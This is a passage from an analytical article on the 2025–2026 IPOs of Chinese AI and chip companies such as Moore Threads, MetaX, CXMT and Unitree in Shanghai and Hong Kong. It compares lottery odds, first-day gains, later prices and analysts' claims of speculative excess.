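State buying raises a different problem, moral hazard, in which people take larger risks because they expect someone else to limit their losses. At the June forum, China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, discussed a possible scheme for lending to non-bank financial firms in particular emergencies, and said its design would have to balance market stability against moral hazard, according to 中国证券报.

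Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, argued for state support in an interview with Yicai Global. He expected the November measures to break a cycle of irrational declines, in which falling prices frighten people into selling, which pushes prices down further. He also thought state support was changing from an emergency tool into a permanent part of economic policy.

The case for calling price declines irrational was weak in July, since the STAR 50 ended the month still well up for the year. It was stronger by late November. Xinhua reported that ChiNext shares had become cheaper than ever before relative to their past profits, although a low ratio can also mean that investors expect profits to fall.

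Prices kept falling after the state's purchases in July, which disappointed investors who had counted on its help and should have discouraged speculation. The November gains encouraged speculation instead, because STAR Market shares rose almost four times as much as the Shanghai Composite, and people who held the riskiest shares gained the most. If investors agree with Tian that such support is now permanent, they have less reason to be careful about what they pay for the next AI company in Shanghai.

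## How the cases compare, and whether this was speculative excess

Investors who won shares in any of the four Shanghai lotteries below and kept them had more than doubled their money by early December 2026. Most people who bought new AI shares at the end of the first trading day, in either city, had lost money.

| Company and exchange | First day | Retail demand | First-day gain | Latest price | Against offer price | Against first close |
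|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads, Shanghai | 5 December 2025 | 2,750 times (0.036%) | +425% | 272.57 yuan, 4 December | +139% | −55% |
| MetaX, Shanghai | 17 December 2025 | 2,986 times (0.033%) | +693% | about 390 yuan, 27 November | +273% | −53% |
| Biren, Hong Kong | 2 January 2026 | over 2,300 times | +76% | HK$20.10, 30 October | +3% | −42% |
| Z.ai, Hong Kong | 8 January 2026 | about 1,160 times | +13% | HK$329.40, 24 November | +183% | +150% |
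| MiniMax, Hong Kong | 9 January 2026 | about 1,840 times | +109% | about HK$156, 4 December | −5% | −55% |
| Momenta, Hong Kong | 8 July 2026 | 414 times | a loss, or a gain below 10% | – | – | – |
| Luxshare, Hong Kong | 9 July 2026 | 3.78 times | −9.4% or −1.6% | about HK$50, late November | −21% | −13% or −20% |
| CXMT, Shanghai | 27 July 2026 | 212 times (0.471%) | +466% | 39.30 yuan, 4 December | +354% | −20% |
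| Innolight, Hong Kong | 30 July 2026 | about 10 times | −2% | about HK$598, late November | −39% | −38% |
| Unitree, Shanghai | 19 August 2026 | about 5,500 times (0.018%) | +460% | about 746 yuan, 1 December | +395% | −12% |
| Dongshan, Hong Kong | 28 October 2026 | 0.52 times | a slight loss | – | – | – |

The Shanghai multiples are measured after the clawback, and the percentages are the chance that a single entry won. The latest closes for Moore Threads and CXMT come from 第一财经 and 每日经济新闻. A dash marks a missing price. Small differences in the last two columns mean little because these shares move fast. MiniMax was back above its offer price by midday on 7 December. MetaX fell 12.25% to 359.80 yuan on 20 November, according to 中国经济网's *沐曦股份跌12.25% 永盈基金为第一大流通股东* (2026), and was about 8% higher a week later.

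Of the nine companies with a recent price, only Z.ai traded above its first close. An investor who put the same amount into each company at its first close would have been down about 15%, or about 36% without Z.ai.

### Two chip designers, two cities

The listings of MetaX in Shanghai and Biren in Hong Kong are the closest thing to a controlled comparison between the two markets. Both companies design GPUs and were losing money when they listed, sixteen days apart. Their offer prices valued each at a little over 40 billion yuan. At the end of its first trading day, MetaX was worth about 332 billion yuan, while Biren was worth about 75 billion at the end of its own.

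MetaX and Biren had similar revenue in the first half of 2026, at 1.32 billion and 1.24 billion yuan, so sales don't explain the difference. But their buyers had different choices. An investor in Hong Kong who wants a GPU stock can buy Nvidia, while currency controls limit most mainland savers to domestic stocks, which included very few GPU designers.

The gap also lasted, with MetaX still worth more than three times as much as Biren at their latest prices. First-day excitement alone would probably have worn off within weeks, so the separation of the two markets seems to explain much of the gap. Shanghai investors may be overpaying for a small supply of shares, or Hong Kong investors may be too pessimistic about a chip designer that US export controls help.

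Luxshare, Innolight and Dongshan, the three companies that already had shares in Shenzhen, all closed below their offer prices on their first day in Hong Kong. The mainland price limited what buyers could hope to gain, but timing also mattered, since all three listed in July or later. Momenta, which had no mainland shares, also did poorly in July, while the three companies that listed in January all rose.

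### Did profits matter?

Profits made no visible difference to first-day gains in Shanghai. Moore Threads and MetaX, which were losing money, rose 425% and 693%, while the profitable CXMT and Unitree rose 466% and 460%.

Investors who bought at the first close have since lost more than half their money on Moore Threads and MetaX, and 20% and 12% on CXMT and Unitree, which were profitable. But Moore Threads and MetaX had been trading for seven or eight months longer. MetaX was above its first close seven months after its debut, so a comparison at the same age would favour it over both CXMT and Unitree, even though it was making a loss when it listed. 郑 reports that MetaX reached a record of more than 900 yuan in July. It then lost 51% between 15 July and 16 September, when AI shares were falling around the world.

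The pattern is reversed in Hong Kong. Luxshare and Innolight earn billions of yuan a year but trade well below their offer prices. Z.ai trades at nearly three times its offer price, although its loss in the first half of 2026 was more than twice its revenue. Buyers of a profitable company can still lose money if the price already reflects an expectation that profits will keep growing.

The profitable companies have fallen less from their peaks. Z.ai lost 86% from its June high, Biren 72% and Moore Threads 71%, while CXMT is about a third below the 60 yuan it reached in July and Unitree is about a third below its opening price. Unitree fits the pattern only because it has recovered since mid-October, when it was down 63%.

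### What a subscription multiple can show

In Hong Kong, the retail multiple predicted first-day performance fairly well. All three companies with multiples above 1,000 gained, Momenta at 414 rose little or not at all, and the three at about 10 or less closed below their offer prices. Applicants there put up cash and can end up with shares they don't want, so they apply for more when they expect a rise. The multiple did not predict later performance, as Z.ai had the lowest of the three January multiples and did by far the best.

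In Shanghai, the multiple didn't even predict first-day gains. Unitree's multiple was about 26 times CXMT's, but their first-day gains differed by less than six percentage points. The multiple there mostly reflects how few shares are on offer.

The number of applicants is a better measure of how far the enthusiasm spread. Unitree's 9.78 million accounts equal about 4% of the 250.67 million investors in the mainland market at the end of 2025, although many of the others did not meet the STAR Market's entry conditions. But a large number of applicants doesn't prove that people were excited about AI. One test would be whether a less exciting company, such as a maker of industrial valves, drew as many applicants in the same weeks. If it did, people were probably applying because the share lottery is free to enter. CXMT and Unitree are very different businesses, but their totals were within 4%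 of each other, which suggests that many of the same people apply for every new listing.

Such people can be acting quite sensibly. Suppose a new Shanghai share either gains 466% on its first day, as CXMT did, or loses half its value, and call the probability of the loss *q*. A winner who sells at the close breaks even on average when:

466 × (1 − *q*) = 50 × *q*, so *q* = 466 ÷ 516, or about 90%

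Applying is worthwhile unless about nine in ten new shares halve on the first day, so applicants can see that the odds are good without having a view on memory chips.

The same habit was much harder to defend in Hong Kong by the summer. If a share is as likely to lose 10% as to gain 10%, the average profit is zero before costs. Of the 33 companies that listed there between July and 23 October, 16 closed below their offer prices on the first day. The winner's curse makes the true odds for investors worse than this.

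### Low offer prices or overexcited buyers?

A large first-day gain can occur because the offer price was too low, in which case the gain should last, or because the first day's buyers paid too much, in which case the price should fall back.

Data on a larger group of listings suggest that both causes were at work. *鲸算π丨宇树科技上市满月，市值蒸发超2300亿元* (董 and 任, 2026) used figures from the data provider Wind on fifteen companies that listed in August and had traded for at least twenty days. By the twentieth trading day, all fifteen had fallen from their first-day prices, most by 20% to 40%. Unitree had the second-largest fall, 44%, but was still 212% above its offer price. The two companies with larger first-day gains, Chaochun Yingcai (超纯应材) and Pinzhun Laser (频准激光), were 449% and 309% above theirs.

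The part of the first-day gain that remains at a later date gives a rough way to separate the two causes:

share of gain left = (later price − offer price) ÷ (first close − offer price)

CXMT gained 40.34 yuan on its first day. On 4 December it was 30.64 yuan above the offer price, so 76% of the gain remained.

| Company | Measured on | Share of first-day gain left |
|---|---|---|
| Chaochun Yingcai | 20th trading day | 68% |
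| Pinzhun Laser | 20th trading day | 60% |
| Unitree | 20th trading day | 46% |
| Unitree | 15 October, lowest price | 36% |
| Unitree | 1 December | 86% |
| CXMT | 27 August | 125% |
| CXMT | 4 December | 76% |
| MetaX | 20 November | 35% |
| Moore Threads | 4 December | 33% |

Even after heavy falls, about a third or more of each stock's gain remained, so the offer prices were low by the standards of a weak market as well as a strong one. Unitree's lowest price was still more than two and a half times what lottery winners had paid.

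It is harder to say how much of the rest was overpayment. Prices also fell because of later news that first-day buyers could hardly have foreseen, such as the worldwide selloff in AI hardware. For Unitree, the same calculation gives 36% or 86% depending on the date. The calculation also treats the later price as correct, and Unitree's price on 1 December was nearly 650 times its annualized profit. If that price was too high, some of the gain that has lasted so far is also excess.

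The August group is better evidence of overpayment, because twenty trading days leave less time for a company's prospects to change. Fifteen companies in different businesses all fell, which would be surprising if first-day buyers were as likely to pay too little as too much. But the sample is small and covers a single month, and technology shares were weak in September.

### Why the offer prices were so low

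Ren (2026), in *China memory giant CXMT's US$10 billion IPO is a flop*, treats CXMT's 466% gain as a failure because the company could have raised far more. At the 4 December price, it could have raised the same 66.6 billion yuan by selling about 1.7 billion shares instead of 7.7 billion. Selling the extra 6 billion or so shares cost existing shareholders, including the city of Hefei, part of their stake.

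Ren blames politics for the low offering price. CXMT reserved half of its initial offering for strategic investors such as state pension funds and insurers, which had to hold their shares for at least a year and wanted a price low enough to be safe. CXMT also had no controlling shareholder to argue for a higher price, because Hefei held its stake of more than 36% through several separate vehicles.

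Unitree is a good test of this explanation. It gave strategic investors only a fifth of its shares, and its founder, Wang Xingxing, had a strong reason to want a high price because he held about 31% of the company, including shares held through staff vehicles. Yet Unitree's first-day gain was almost the same as CXMT's. Shanghai's bidding rules, which both companies had to follow, explain the low prices better. Politics may still have lowered CXMT's price.

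### Who gained and who lost

Some early investors gained far more than any lottery winner. 第一财经 reports that one venture fund put about 1.9 million yuan into Moore Threads in 2020. At the 4 December close, the fund's remaining shares were worth about 4.6 billion yuan, more than 2,400 times its original investment. The fund had risked the company failing, and the lock-up prevented it from selling those shares during the first year of trading.

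Retail investors who won CXMT shares had a combined paper gain of 155 billion yuan at the first close. Investors who bought that day spent about 140 billion yuan on some 2.7 billion shares. Those shares were worth about 106 billion yuan on 4 December, a loss of about 34 billion if the buyers all kept them. The winners gained far more than the buyers lost because most of the gain came at the expense of CXMT's existing shareholders, who had sold part of the company cheaply.

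First-day buyers of Unitree paid 23.2 billion yuan for shares that were worth about 10.4 billion at the October low and 19.2 billion on 1 December. Many of them must have sold in between, so their actual losses depend on when they sold.

Individuals do most of the trading on the mainland, but some of these buyers were professionals. A mutual fund was the largest holder of MetaX's tradable shares at the end of September, with 2.6%, according to 中国经济网.

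### What analysts made of it

Some analysts gave their views in August, during the boom, so their judgements were partly forecasts. Others gave theirs in late November, when they had the easier task of explaining losses that had already happened.

Ruiying Zhao, a senior research analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, told Chan that an appetite for AI and robotics was driving the boom and questioned whether sentiment would be enough. Zhao said that for the market to last, investors would want "sustainable revenue, visible profit margins, and realistic valuations".

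Zhao's conditions did not separate the winners from the losers over a few months. Innolight had the revenue and the margins and traded at about 39 times annualized profit, yet it lost 39%. Unitree had a far less realistic valuation and held up much better. The conditions better explain the falls from the peak, which were worst at companies like Z.ai and Moore Threads that had been valued at hundreds of times their revenue. Zhao was also talking about a durable market, and a few months is a short test of that.

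The conditions point in different directions for Moore Threads. Its revenue is growing very fast, but its gross margin fell from 67.35% in the first quarter to 49.26% in the second, partly because memory had become more expensive, according to 苏. The broker Guotai Haitong forecasts that revenue will rise from 5.2 billion yuan in 2026 to 30 billion in 2028, and profit from 194 million to 9.1 billion. The company's early December value of about 128 billion yuan is only 14 times that forecast 2028 profit. The broker's target price of 663 yuan is above the first day's close, so in its view the people who bought that day had not overpaid. The forecast profit and the target price both depend on revenue growing almost sixfold in two years.

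Sean Xiang of Hermitage Capital told DealStreetAsia that "we are undeniably in the second half of a bull market", but admitted that nobody knew when it would end. His caution was justified and, if anything, late, because Z.ai and Biren had peaked two months earlier and the Hang Seng Index had peaked in January. He also expected another six months of good conditions for listings, which proved wrong.

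In the same article Jireh Li, a partner at the venture firm INCE Capital, saw a "flight to quality" and expected the gap between strong and weak listings to widen. Innolight was by most standards the strongest company to list in Hong Kong in the second half of the year, but investors who bought at its offer price did worse than those who bought Luxshare at its offer price. An AI venture capitalist who spoke anonymously said that some older technology companies waiting to list were rebranding themselves as AI businesses so that their private backers could finally sell, and that the supply of such companies already seemed to exceed demand.

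Gordon Crosbie-Walsh, a managing director at ARC Group, was the most optimistic. He thought there was "still very wide interest" in Chinese AI companies and that investors were looking beyond the model developers to their suppliers. He advises companies on IPOs, so he earns more when they believe investor demand is strong.

Dongshan was just the kind of supplier he had in mind. Two months later, institutions ordered 2.17 times the Dongshan shares available to them, while retail investors ordered about half of theirs. Institutions were still interested, but at a price more than 30% below the Shenzhen price. Private investors also valued Moonshot at $50 billion in October. But a claim about demand that leaves out the price is hard to refute, because almost any company can find buyers if its shares are cheap enough.

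Maxence Visseau of Arkevium Capital thought that the new listings "were priced for the peak of the cycle", according to China Money Network. This fits Luxshare, which priced its shares in early July at the highest price its prospectus allowed. It fits Innolight less well, because technology shares had already been falling for over a week when it cut its price. It doesn't fit the Shanghai listings of CXMT and Unitree. Both companies sold their shares at the peak or soon after it, but the bidding rules had kept their offer prices far below the market's, so the shares still trade at more than four times those prices.

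Ann Yu's firm, Jadewell Family Office, stopped buying Hong Kong IPOs after the summer correction, and by November her clients expected little from the market. That decision would have kept them out of Dongshan's weak debut. The decision is better evidence of how demand disappeared than of whether earlier buyers had paid too much.

### Where the charge of excess holds

Speculative excess means that people pay prices no plausible forecast of a company's profits can justify, usually because they expect to sell to someone else for more. The millions of lottery applications are poor evidence of this, because applicants were asking for shares at a fraction of the market price, and those who planned to sell on the first day were not betting on rising prices.

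The people who bought from them paid widely varying prices. The case for excess is strongest for those who bought Z.ai and Moore Threads at their peaks, because they paid for growth that even a very successful company could not deliver in time. The case is also strong for those who bought Unitree at its opening price, though the shares have recovered enough that a patient buyer might yet be proved right.

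CXMT is the weakest case for speculative excess, because even its first closing price valued the company at only about 31 times its annualized profit forecast. Buyers could still lose a lot if memory prices collapse, but that would come from misjudging an industry cycle, which professional investors commonly do too.

Scarcity inflated some prices as well. Moore Threads fell 20% on the day its first large lock-up ended, and a company representative blamed the larger float and said that the business was normal (张, 2026, *摩尔线程20%跌停！2577万股周一解禁，12月还有1.86亿股待解禁*). Investors had known the date for nine months, so the release should have moved the shares much less if they had been pricing the company only on its expected profits. But Z.ai rose 13% when its first lock-up ended, so a larger supply did not always lower the price.

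Retail enthusiasm explains much less of the losses in Hong Kong. Innolight and Luxshare, two of the year's largest share sales there, fell 39% and 21% below their offer prices, and retail investors had shown only modest interest in either. Institutions and cornerstone investors bought about 90% of the shares in each offering.
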